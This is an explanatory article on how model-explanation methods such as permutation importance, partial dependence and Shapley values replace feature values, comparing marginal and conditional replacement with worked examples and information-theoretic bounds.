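# When replacing input features keeps the data distribution: the "true to the data" criterion for model explanations

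## How explanation methods replace feature values

In machine learning, a model explanation describes how much each input contributed to a model's output. In a simple linear model, the coefficients show this directly. Tree ensembles and neural networks carry out too many operations for anyone to read an input's role from the parameters, so analysts change some of the inputs, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that work by removing inputs from a model, including several of the most widely used tools.

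Most models need a value for every input, so an analyst who wants to remove an input has to replace its value with another. (Some methods train a new model without the input, but then they explain the new model rather than the one in use.) When inputs depend on one another, the replacement may be inconsistent with the remaining values, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some want explanations that are "true to the model", which credit only the inputs that the fitted function uses, while others want explanations that are "true to the data", which respect the dependence between inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), still describes the choice of replacement values as a tension between these two aims.

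### A small table of applicants

Suppose a lender has a model that uses each applicant's income, debt and age to predict how large a loan they will pay back. These inputs are called features. Amounts of money are in thousands.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age | Loan repaid | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 33 | 28 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 47 | 32 | 30 |
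| D | 80 | 30 | 68 | 48 | 50 |

The model is f(income, debt, age) = income − debt. It takes age as an input but does not use it. The lender turns away anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, so the data include no such people.

In this example, these four rows are the whole population, and each has probability 1/4. The joint distribution, P(X), gives the probability of every combination of feature values. An income of 20 with a debt of 10 has probability 1/4, and an income of 20 with a debt of 30 has probability zero. The support of the distribution is the set of combinations with nonzero probability. The marginal distribution of debt ignores the other columns, so debt is 10 or 30 with probability 1/2 each. A conditional distribution takes some values as known. Given an income of 20, debt is certain to be 10, and given a debt of 10, income is equally likely to be 20 or 40. The conditional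 and marginal distributions differ here because income and debt are dependent. If income and debt were independent, knowing one would not change the probabilities for the other, and the two distributions would be the same.

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. It measures how much worse a model predicts after somebody scrambles one column. The recipe has three steps: compute the model's average error on the real rows, shuffle the column of interest while leaving every other column alone, and compute the average error again. The importance of the feature is the rise:

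importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error on the real rows

In the applicants' table every prediction misses the repaid loan by 2, so the average error is 2. If shuffling the debt column swaps the debts of A and C and leaves those of B and D unchanged, A's prediction falls to 20 − 30 = −10, a miss of 22, and C's rises to 60 − 10 = 50, a miss of 18. The average error becomes (22 + 2 + 18 + 2) / 4 = 11, so the importance of debt is 11 − 2 = 9. The result depends on the shuffle, so analysts usually average several. In this table the average error over every possible shuffle is also 11. Shuffling age changes no prediction, so its importance is zero.

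Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of the difference and call it "model reliance". A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature does no harm. Debt in the example scores 11 / 2 = 5.5. They also specify that scrambling must remove all the feature's information about the outcome while preserving its marginal distribution. A shuffle does both, since the column still holds two 10s and two 30s but the debts are no longer matched to the people they belong to.

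### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how the average prediction moves as one feature moves. To get the height of the curve at a value x, set the feature to x in every row, run the model on all the altered rows and average:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(row i with feature j set to x)

For a debt of 10, the four altered rows give predictions of 10, 30, 50 and 70, with an average of 40. For a debt of 30, they give −10, 10, 30 and 50, with an average of 20. The plot falls by one unit of loan for each unit of debt, as the formula for f does. Plotting a separate line for each row instead of the average gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot.

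Although there is no shuffling here, the rows change in much the same way, because each applicant keeps their income and receives a debt value chosen without regard to it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, therefore group permutation importance, partial dependence and ICE plots together as "permute-and-predict" methods. In their view, these methods are attractive because they need little computation, work with any model, have no settings to tune and are easy to explain to users.

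### The Shapley value

Permutation importance and partial dependence describe a model over a whole data set, while a Shapley value can explain a single prediction, such as why applicant A gets 10 when the average applicant gets 30. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who come to work. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that person joins, taken over all the groups they could join.

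In a model the features play the part of the employees. The value function v(S) then stands for the model's expected output given only the features in S. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials look worse than they are. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, if the features arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features can arrive. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, which makes the exact sum infeasible in general beyond about 20 features, and most software samples.

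Dropping age from the model keeps the sum short, since the two remaining features, income and debt, can become known in only two orders. Applicant A has an income of 20 and a debt of 10. The value of v is A's prediction, 10, when both features are known and the average prediction, 30, when neither is. The Shapley values of income and debt must therefore add up to 10 − 30 = −20.

The values v(income) and v(debt) are harder to define because each leaves one feature unknown. One option is to draw the unknown feature from its marginal distribution. For v(income), A's income is combined with debts of 10 and 30, which are equally likely. The predictions are 10 and −10, so v(income) = 0. Similarly, v(debt) averages the predictions for A's debt of 10 combined with all four incomes. This gives 40, the height of the partial dependence plot at a debt of 10. If income is added first, it contributes 0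 − 30 = −30 and debt then adds 10 − 0 = 10. If debt is added first, it contributes 40 − 30 = 10 and income then adds 10 − 40 = −30. Both orders therefore attribute −30 to income and +10 to debt.

The other option is to draw the replaced feature's value from the conditional distribution. People with an income of 20 have a debt of 10, so v(income) = 10. People with a debt of 10 have incomes of 20 or 40, so v(debt) = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. If income is added first, the contributions are −20 for income and 0 for debt. If debt is added first, they are −10 each. The averages over the two orders are −15 for income and −5 for debt.

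| Stand-in for the missing feature | v(neither) | v(income) | v(debt) | v(both) | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | −30 | +10 |
| Conditional draw | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Fixed value of zero | 0 | 20 | −10 | 10 | +20 | −10 |

Debt changes sign between rows even though the model and the applicant are the same, and every row is correct. Debt gets +10 when the method follows the formula, where a low debt helps an applicant. It gets −5 when the method follows the data, because a low debt is a sign of a low income there, and someone who learns only that A owes 10 should lower their expectation from 30 to 20. The last row compares A with an imaginary person who earns nothing and owes nothing, so A's income counts strongly in A's favor.

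Shapley's uniqueness proof cannot determine which line to use, because it takes v as given. He proved that his division is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning for models because there are so many ways to build v from f.

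### The replacement rules

An analyst who replaces two or more features together must also choose how to combine the replacement values. Suppose the analyst keeps A's age of 24 and replaces income and debt. The analyst could use fixed values, such as the averages of 50 and 20, which no applicant has. Both values could instead come from one randomly chosen row, such as D's 80 and 30, which keeps a real pair of income and debt but assigns it to a 24-year-old. Income and debt could also come from different rows, which can yield 20 and 30. Finally, the analyst could draw only from people aged 24, which in this table gives A's own 20 and 10.

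| Rule | Source of the new values | What it keeps | What it breaks | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The same chosen values every time, such as zeros or averages | The kept features only | The spread of the replaced features, and their dependence on the kept ones | default values, single-value removal, single-reference value, Baseline Shapley |
| Marginal replacement | The joint distribution of the replaced features, without regard to the kept ones | Dependence among the replaced features | Dependence between replaced and kept features | interventional, unconditional, off-manifold, Random Baseline Shapley |
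| Independent draw of each feature | Each replaced feature's own marginal distribution | The spread of each feature by itself | All dependence that involves a replaced feature | product of marginals |
| Conditional replacement | The distribution of the replaced features given the kept ones | All dependence, if the draw uses the true conditional distribution | Nothing in principle, but somebody has to estimate that distribution | observational, on-manifold, conditional expectation Shapley |

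When only one feature is replaced, marginal replacement and the independent draw are the same, so there was no need to distinguish them in the two-feature calculation.

Fixed baselines are common for images, where a method may set pixels to zero or to grey. However, the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues give a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. With a baseline of all zeros, gender gets a Shapley value of 0 or −10 for the same person, depending on which sex is coded as 0. Marginal replacement averages over many real rows, so users need not pick a single baseline. Covert and colleagues record that both permutation tests and the default setting of the SHAP software use marginal replacement. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each feature independently. A cruder method draws each feature uniformly over its range,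 which discards even the shape of its distribution.

### Competing names

The names in the last column of the table come from different research groups, and some are misleading. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" to "interventional" because the intervention changes only the number given to the model, not anyone's real debt, whereas "interventional" sounds like a claim about cause and effect in the world. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, call the same rule "unconditional". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls it the "independence approach", because it would match the conditional rule if the features were independent. Covert and colleagues use "joint marginal" for the distribution of the replaced features taken together, as in the second row of the table, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use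 "Joint-Marginal" for the opposite, the independent draw in the third row.

Two other terms use "marginal" and "conditional" in senses unrelated to how features are replaced. In game theory, the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is called a "marginal contribution", whichever distribution is used to compute v. An individual conditional expectation plot doesn't use conditional replacement, since it varies one feature without considering which values are likely given the others.

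SHAP, the most popular family of Shapley methods, causes the most confusion. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined the value function as a conditional expectation. Because this is difficult to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional draw into a marginal one. A second approximation also assumes that the model is linear and replaces the missing features with their averages. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal version. It combines the known values of the case being explained with the remaining values from a set of background rows and averages the predictions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) describes this step and defends it as the better choice. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) instead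 tries to estimate the original conditional expectation.

Both versions are still used. According to *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, they are now commonly called "marginal Shapley values" and "conditional Shapley values", and the marginal version remains in heavy use because it is much simpler to compute and has convenient software. TreeSHAP, the fast version for tree models, offers a choice between a marginal value function and an approximately conditional one. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "SHAP values" alone which version a report used.

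### A row that cannot exist

The shuffle in which A and C swapped debts created two spliced rows, inputs that join feature values from different real rows. One of them, an income of 60 with a debt of 10, is missing from this small table but satisfies the lender's rule, so such a person might apply later. The other, an income of 20 with a debt of 30, breaks the rule, so no amount of further data will contain it. The model still predicts a loan of minus 10,000 for it, and that one prediction accounts for 22 of the 44 points of error behind debt's importance score. Over all possible shuffles of the debt column, one row in four breaks the rule.

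Replacing feature values in real data sets can produce impossible combinations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions children who are retired. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) lists people who finished high school before they were born, residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic. Hooker and Mentch observe that a test of how much pregnancy matters, in a model that also has gender as a feature, would query the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. Less absurd combinations are harder to classify as possible or impossible, and Mase and colleagues concede that there is no reliable way to say exactly where the support of a distribution ends.

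A model will output a prediction for a retired child, but its training data contained no such case, so the prediction is an extrapolation far from that data. This raises the question of whether an explanation of how the model treats actual applicants should include such predictions.

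## When a replacement leaves the joint distribution unchanged

An analyst can avoid rows such as the applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 30 by changing how the replacement values are drawn. A way of drawing them passes the test if the altered rows, taken together, have the same joint distribution as the real ones. The test applies to the population because a single row can change a lot without affecting the distribution. For example, two applicants with the same debt can exchange incomes.

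### Definition and two proofs

Let S be the set of features to replace and R the rest. For one row, write s for the old values of S, r for the values of R, and z for the new values that take the place of s. A replacement is a rule q(z | s, r), the probability of drawing z for a row that had s and r. If the analyst applies the rule to the whole population, the altered rows have the distribution

Q(z, r) = Σₛ P(s, r) q(z | s, r)

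with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. The replacement is distribution-preserving if Q(z, r) = P(z, r) for every combination of z and r.

Conditional replacement always meets this condition. It draws z from its distribution given r, so q(z | s, r) = P(z | r), and

Q(z, r) = P(z | r) Σₛ P(s, r) = P(z | r) P(r) = P(z, r).

Marginal replacement ignores r, so q(z | s, r) = P(z), and

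Q(z, r) = P(z) Σₛ P(s, r) = P(z) P(r).

This equals P(z, r) for every combination only if X_S and X_R are independent, since that is what independence means.

The applicants show both results, if we leave age aside. A and B both have a debt of 10, so a conditional draw gives each of them an income of 20 or 40. A may end up with B's income, but each of the four real pairs of income and debt still has probability 1/4. A marginal draw of debt produces eight pairs with probability 1/8 each, and no applicant has four of them. (With age among the kept features, a conditional draw would change nothing, because only one applicant has each age.)

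*LUCID* (2026) uses these two draws to define permutation importance and conditional permutation importance. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package, also includes "relative feature importance", where the analyst draws the new value given only a chosen subset G of the other features. An empty G gives the marginal draw, and a G that contains all the other features gives the conditional draw. With any other G, the replacement preserves the joint distribution only if the features outside G add no information about the replaced feature beyond what G provides.

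The definition does not require a replacement to remove any information. Leaving every row unchanged preserves the distribution but explains nothing about the model. A less obvious case is replacing x with 1 − x in a model that computes x(1 − x), an example that *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses for another purpose. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the other features, this replacement preserves the joint distribution. The output never changes, so x looks irrelevant even though the model depends entirely on it.

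Analysts therefore add a second requirement, that the new value be independent of the old one given the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition, which uses an independent copy of the feature given the rest. Then q(z | s, r) can't depend on s, so it must equal Q(z | r). If the replacement also preserves the distribution, Q(z | r) must equal P(z | r), so drawing from the conditional distribution is the only rule that satisfies both requirements.

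### Mutual information as the distance between real and spliced rows

Marginal replacement does little damage when the features are nearly independent and a lot when one feature almost determines another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on this. For a real distribution P and an altered distribution Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

which is the average, over real rows, of the logarithm of how much more probable the row is under P than under Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For spliced rows Q is P(s) P(r), and the formula becomes

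D(real ‖ spliced) = Σ P(s, r) ln [ P(s, r) / (P(s) P(r)) ] = I(X_S; X_R).

The right-hand side is exactly the mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one set of variables reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the outcome of a fair coin flip contains ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. In the applicants' table, each real pair of income and debt values has probability 1/4 among the real rows and 1/8 among the spliced ones, so the mutual information is ln 2.

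The order of the arguments matters. D(spliced ‖ real) is infinite for the applicants because some spliced rows have probability zero in the real data. Mutual information is still finite for the applicants, so a modest value does not rule out impossible rows.

The intermediate rule draws X_S given only a subset G of the kept features. Its divergence is the conditional mutual information I(X_S; X_rest | X_G), where "rest" means the kept features outside G. This is the dependence between X_S and X_rest that remains once X_G is known, and adding kept features to G never increases it.

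### How far the average prediction can move

A small divergence limits how much splicing can change a model's average output. Suppose the output f always lies between a and b. The difference between the average on real rows and the average on spliced rows is

Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] f(x) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] [f(x) − a]

where subtracting a makes no difference because P and Q both sum to 1. The factor f(x) − a lies between 0 and b − a. The sum is therefore largest when f equals b wherever P exceeds Q and equals a everywhere else, and then it comes to b − a times the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps that distance at √(D/2), with D in nats. Since D is the mutual information here,

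| average on real rows − average on spliced rows | ≤ (b − a) √(I/2).

*For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (2020) uses the same argument to bound the change in the probability of an event. The bound on averages is also a special case of a lemma that Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove to limit how much a learning algorithm overfits. Their bound, √(2σ²I), also covers unbounded outputs whose tails under splicing are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An output between a and b meets this condition with σ = (b − a)/2, which gives the formula above.

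At 2 nats the bound equals the full range of the output, so it is useless. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces √(I/2) with √(1 − e^(−I)), which always stays below 1. Below 2 nats the original bound is informative, but the actual shift can be much smaller. Predictions for the eight spliced pairs of applicants run from −10 to 70, so the bound is 80 × √(0.69/2), or about 47. The actual shift is zero, because the average of income − debt depends only on the average income and the average debt, and splicing changes neither.

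The average gap is zero only because the individual gaps cancel. For applicants who owe 10, v(debt) is 40 with marginal draws and 20 with conditional draws. For those who owe 30, it is 20 with marginal draws and 40 with conditional draws. The marginal value is therefore 20 too high for half the applicants and 20 too low for the other half. The same bound also limits the average size of these gaps. To show this, we apply the bound to the draws of the unknown features with the known features fixed, then average over the known values. Because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, the mean absolute gap between the marginal and conditional versions of v is also at most (b − a) √(I/2). So low mutual information guarantees that the choice of draw hardly matters for most people, while high mutual information shows only that it could matter.

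### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose X₁ and X₂ follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation ρ of 0.9. They could be two thermometers in the same room, on some standardized scale. For a pair like this the mutual information is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln 0.19 ≈ 0.83 nats.

The variance of the difference X₁ − X₂ is 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 0.2. Drawing a new X₁ from its marginal distribution removes the correlation and raises this variance to 2. If we instead draw X₁ from its conditional distribution given X₂, the new value is 0.9 X₂ plus independent noise with variance 0.19. The difference is then −0.1 X₂ plus the noise, and its variance is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.2, as in the real data.

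| Treatment of X₁ | Variance of X₁ | Variance of X₁ − X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1 | 0.2 |
| Conditional draw | 1 | 0.2 |
| Marginal draw | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed at its average, 0 | 0 | 1 |

How much this matters depends on the model. A model that averages the two readings has the same mean output on real and spliced rows. But an alarm that outputs 1 when the readings differ by more than 1, and 0 otherwise, goes off for about 2.5% of real rows and 48% of spliced ones. This shift of 0.45 in the mean output is not far below the upper bound, which is √(0.83/2), or about 0.64, for an output with a range of 1. An explanation from spliced rows would mostly describe how the alarm behaves when the thermometers disagree, which rarely happens in the real data.

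### Why Shapley values need full independence

Permutation importance replaces one feature at a time, so that feature only has to be independent of the rest taken together. Shapley values are computed over every set of known features, with the others replaced each time. Under marginal replacement, the resulting rows all follow P(X) only if the known and unknown features are independent however the features are divided. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) write in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that splicing is justified only when all the features are independent.

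With 20 features there are 524,287 ways to divide them into two groups, but nobody has to test them all. It suffices to check each feature against all the others taken together, which takes d checks for d features. If X₁ is independent of (X₂, …, X_d), the joint distribution factors:

P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁) P(x₂, …, x_d).

If X₂ is independent of all the others, it is in particular independent of (X₃, …, X_d), so P(x₂) comes out of the second factor in the same way. Repeating this for each feature leaves P(x₁) P(x₂) ⋯ P(x_d). The features are then mutually independent, and so are any two groups of them. (The last check is redundant, since by then only one feature is left.)

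Checking that features are independent in pairs is not enough to show that a marginal draw preserves the joint distribution. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let X₃ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, but X₁ and X₂ together determine X₃, so replacing X₃ with a draw from its marginal distribution produces an impossible row half the time. Zero correlation is not enough either, because uncorrelated features can still be dependent.

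Real features are seldom exactly independent, and small dependencies add up. If the mutual information between each feature and all the others together is at most ε nats, the mutual information between any two groups of features is at most (d − 1)ε, because each step of the factoring adds at most ε to the divergence between the joint distribution and the full product. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.19 nats, and a typical gap between the marginal and conditional values of v could reach 31% of the output's range. This is a worst case, but a dependence that looks negligible for permutation importance may still matter for Shapley values.

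### Holding a feature at one value

Partial dependence plots and the value function v hold some features at chosen values instead of drawing them from a distribution. If an analyst sets every applicant's debt to 10, debt no longer varies, so the altered rows can't have the original joint distribution, even if debt is independent of everything else in the data. So on a strict reading of the criterion, no partial dependence calculation preserves the distribution.

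The definition becomes useful again once the analyst pools the calculations. If the analyst repeats the partial dependence calculation for each debt in the data, in proportion to how often it occurs, the altered rows together follow P(debt) P(income), as they do after a shuffle. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* writes this operation in the do-notation of causal inference, where do(X = x) means setting X to x by hand while the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. If the analyst instead draws income conditional on debt, the rows for each debt match the part of the real population with that debt, and the rows for all debts together follow the joint distribution P(X).

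With a fixed baseline, the analyst uses the same number for everyone, so there are no varying replacement values to pool. In the thermometer example, setting X₁ to 0 removes its spread and makes the variance of the difference 1, which matches neither the real data nor the spliced rows.

### Staying inside the support

A replacement can fail to preserve the distribution even if it never produces an impossible row. In the thermometer data, an extreme case, the normal density is positive at every pair of readings, so every spliced row is possible. But the density at a pair such as (2, −2) is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times higher among the spliced rows than in the real data. No realistic training set would contain anything like that pair, so the model's output there is an extrapolation.

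Even when every row is real, the joint distribution changes if the rows' proportions change. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018) deliberately changes them to study a feature's effect. The method reweights the real rows to raise the feature's average, for example, while keeping the distribution as close as possible to the original. To raise the applicants' average debt from 20 to 25, it gives C and D a weight of 3/8 each and A and B a weight of 1/8 each. The average prediction then rises from 30 to 35 even though the formula subtracts debt, because people with larger debts in this table also have larger incomes.

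Some guarantees require only that replaced rows stay within the support of the data, even if the joint distribution changes. Frye and colleagues point out that conditional Shapley values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. This holds for any method that never queries a model outside the data, including reweighting real rows. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) studies when importance estimates converge to the right answer. It needs an extra assumption, "support positivity", for permutation importance but not for conditional importance, because good performance on real rows may not carry over to shuffled ones.

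An example from Borgonovo and colleagues shows how much harder it is to match the distribution. They take two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, predict one from the other by regression, and shuffle only the residuals, the part the regression leaves unexplained. Most of the new rows lie close to the real ones, but some fall outside the support. Converting the features to a normal scale before the regression, and back afterward, keeps the new rows within the cloud of real points. Their proof that the new rows also have the right distribution needs the stronger assumption that the features are jointly normal on that scale.

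### Inputs and label together

Permutation importance compares predictions with the label Y, the outcome that the model predicts, so the joint distribution of inputs and label matters too. If an analyst drew a feature's new values given both the other features and the label, the labelled rows would keep their joint distribution. The average error would not change, and every feature would get an importance of zero. An importance measure based on error therefore has to change this joint distribution, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues define the perturbations behind such measures as changes of this kind.

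| Draw for X_S | Distribution of the labelled rows | Divergence from the real labelled rows |
|---|---|---|
| Given the other features and the label | P(X_S, X_R, Y) | 0 |
| Conditional | P(X_S \| X_R) P(X_R, Y) | I(X_S; Y \| X_R) |
| Marginal | P(X_S) P(X_R, Y) | I(X_S; X_R) + I(X_S; Y \| X_R) |

After a conditional draw, the replaced feature is still related to the label through the other features. It loses only the part of its link to the label that they don't account for, measured by I(X_S; Y | X_R). This is an average of KL divergences, one for each value of the other features, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives a short proof that it is zero exactly when X_S and Y are independent given X_R. A conditional draw therefore preserves the joint distribution of inputs and label only when the replaced feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features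 provide. A marginal draw breaks the same link and also the dependence among the inputs, so the resulting rise in error combines both effects.

In the applicants' table, again without age, marginal draws give an importance of 23 for income and 9 for debt. Conditional draws give 8 for income and 0 for debt. Debt scores zero because income determines debt in this table. The bound on averages also holds for errors, provided the mutual information is between the replaced feature and everything else, including the label. For debt, that mutual information is still ln 2 and the errors range from 2 to 22, so the average error can rise by at most 20 × 0.59, or about 12. The actual rise is 9.

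Conditional importance thus measures the information that only the feature itself provides. Reyero Lobo and colleagues make this exact for squared error and the ideal predictor, which outputs the average outcome for every combination of inputs. They show that half the rise in squared error after a conditional draw equals the increase in error from predicting as well as possible without the feature. The rise is halved because the old and new values are two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. If the outcome is X₁ − X₂ in the thermometer example, marginal replacement of X₁ raises the squared error by 2, since the formula depends heavily on X₁, but conditional replacement raises it by only 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, since X₂ already supplies most of the information in X₁.

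The two draws more often give zero importance to the same features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for the ideal predictor and under standard assumptions about noise, marginal importance is zero exactly when conditional importance is, because such a predictor does not use any feature that adds nothing. They assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. Debt in the applicants' table violates this assumption, so it can score 9 by one method and 0 by the other.

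### Two meanings of "true to the data"

The phrase "true to the data" can describe a draw that leaves P(X) unchanged, but it became well known as the name for a goal of explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation should be true to the model if the analyst wants to know why a particular model gave its output, and true to the data if the analyst is using the model to study some mechanism in the world. They recommend marginal Shapley values for the first goal and conditional ones for the second. It is clearer to call the draw "distribution-preserving" and keep "true to the data" for the goal.

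Preserving the distribution and being true to the data often go together, but not always. When features are independent, a marginal draw preserves the distribution, so an explanation can be true to the model without using unrealistic rows. Chen and colleagues simulate this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where both kinds of Shapley value are 1, 2 and 3. They also try to be true to the data using draws that do not preserve the distribution. In a gene expression experiment, they fit an Elastic Net, a linear regression whose penalty tends to share weight among correlated features, and explain it with marginal Shapley values. The credit still spreads across correlated genes because the fitted model spreads its weight across them.

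## The case for explaining the model alone

Marginal replacement breaks the dependence between the replaced features and the others. Its defenders want this because they are asking what a model does with each input. When two inputs move together, the outputs alone can't show which one the model uses.

### The moving company

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, illustrate the problem with a moving company that screens job applicants by computer. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with who gets hired. It matters which one the model uses, because the company could defend a lifting requirement in a discrimination case as a business necessity. Correlations with the decision can't show which one it uses, so they propose an experiment. Suppose the model approves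 20% of the women. If an analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random draw, the approval rate stays the same, but if the analyst replaces lifting ability instead, the rate rises. The analyst concludes that the women were rejected because of their lifting ability, not their gender.

Datta and colleagues call the general version Quantitative Input Influence. For any number Q computed from the model's decisions, such as the share of women it approves,

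influence of a set of inputs on Q = Q on the real rows − Q after replacing that set

The new values come from the joint distribution of the set, regardless of the other inputs, so this is marginal replacement. Some later papers, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, describe the method as drawing each feature independently, but the 2016 definition does that only when the set has one member.

To test the idea, Datta and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on income data from the US census and arrest data from a survey of young people. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without it. In the table, influence is the probability that replacing a person's gender changes their classification.

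| Classifier | Mutual information between gender and decision, gender included | Same, gender left out | Influence of gender, gender included | Same, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Income, random forest | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, random forest | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

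The zeros in the last column are true by definition, since replacing a number that the model never receives can't change its output. Removing gender from the model hardly changed the mutual information, because other inputs carry much of the same information. An auditor who had only the mutual information therefore could not tell which classifiers used gender.

### The inputs as causes

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum turned this intuition into a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an attribute of a real person from the number somebody enters into the model. Applicant A's debt is an attribute, and the 10 in the debt field is an input. Normally the two agree. Attributes can depend on one another for many reasons, such as an unmeasured common cause. The inputs depend on one another only because they copy the attributes.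 The inputs also cause the output, because a computer calculates it from them.

Now let K be the inputs that the analyst wants to set and R the remaining ones. In the notation of Judea Pearl's do-operator, the analyst performs do(X_K = x_K). This overwrites the inputs in K, so they no longer copy the person's attributes, which stay as they were. The inputs in R go on copying their attributes and therefore keep their usual joint distribution, P(x_R). The average output is then

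E[Y | do(X_K = x_K)] = Σ f(x_K, x_R) P(x_R)

where the sum runs over the values of R. This is the marginal version of the value function v(K). If the analyst only observes that the inputs in K have these values, the average is

E[Y | X_K = x_K] = Σ f(x_K, x_R) P(x_R | x_K)

which is the conditional version. It includes the effect of the inputs in K and also whatever their values reveal about the other attributes.

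The two values of v(debt) for applicant A fit this description. If a clerk overwrites the debt field with 10 in all four applications, the average prediction becomes 40, while the average prediction for the applicants who actually owe 10 is 20. The difference comes from those applicants' lower incomes, so Janzing and colleagues would say it has nothing to do with how the debt field affects the output.

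On this view, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm was right but they justified it incorrectly, and better estimates of the conditional expectation only move SHAP further from the correct target. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also uses the definition that Janzing and colleagues defend, and describes it as the version in TreeSHAP. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal value function a hard intervention in their 2026 survey.

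The argument requires no knowledge of how the real attributes affect one another, so its results don't show what causes what outside the model. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales input raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that the average effect of changing an input is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that several demanding conditions hold. There must be no unobserved variables, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The model must also have learned the conditional probabilities exactly, and the independences in the data must match those in the true causal graph. If some direct cause is missing and has no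 observed cause or effect among the features, Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues give a very small example of what goes wrong with conditional draws. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are fair coin flips coded 0 and 1, and they always come out the same. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1) the calculation is:

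| Draw | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

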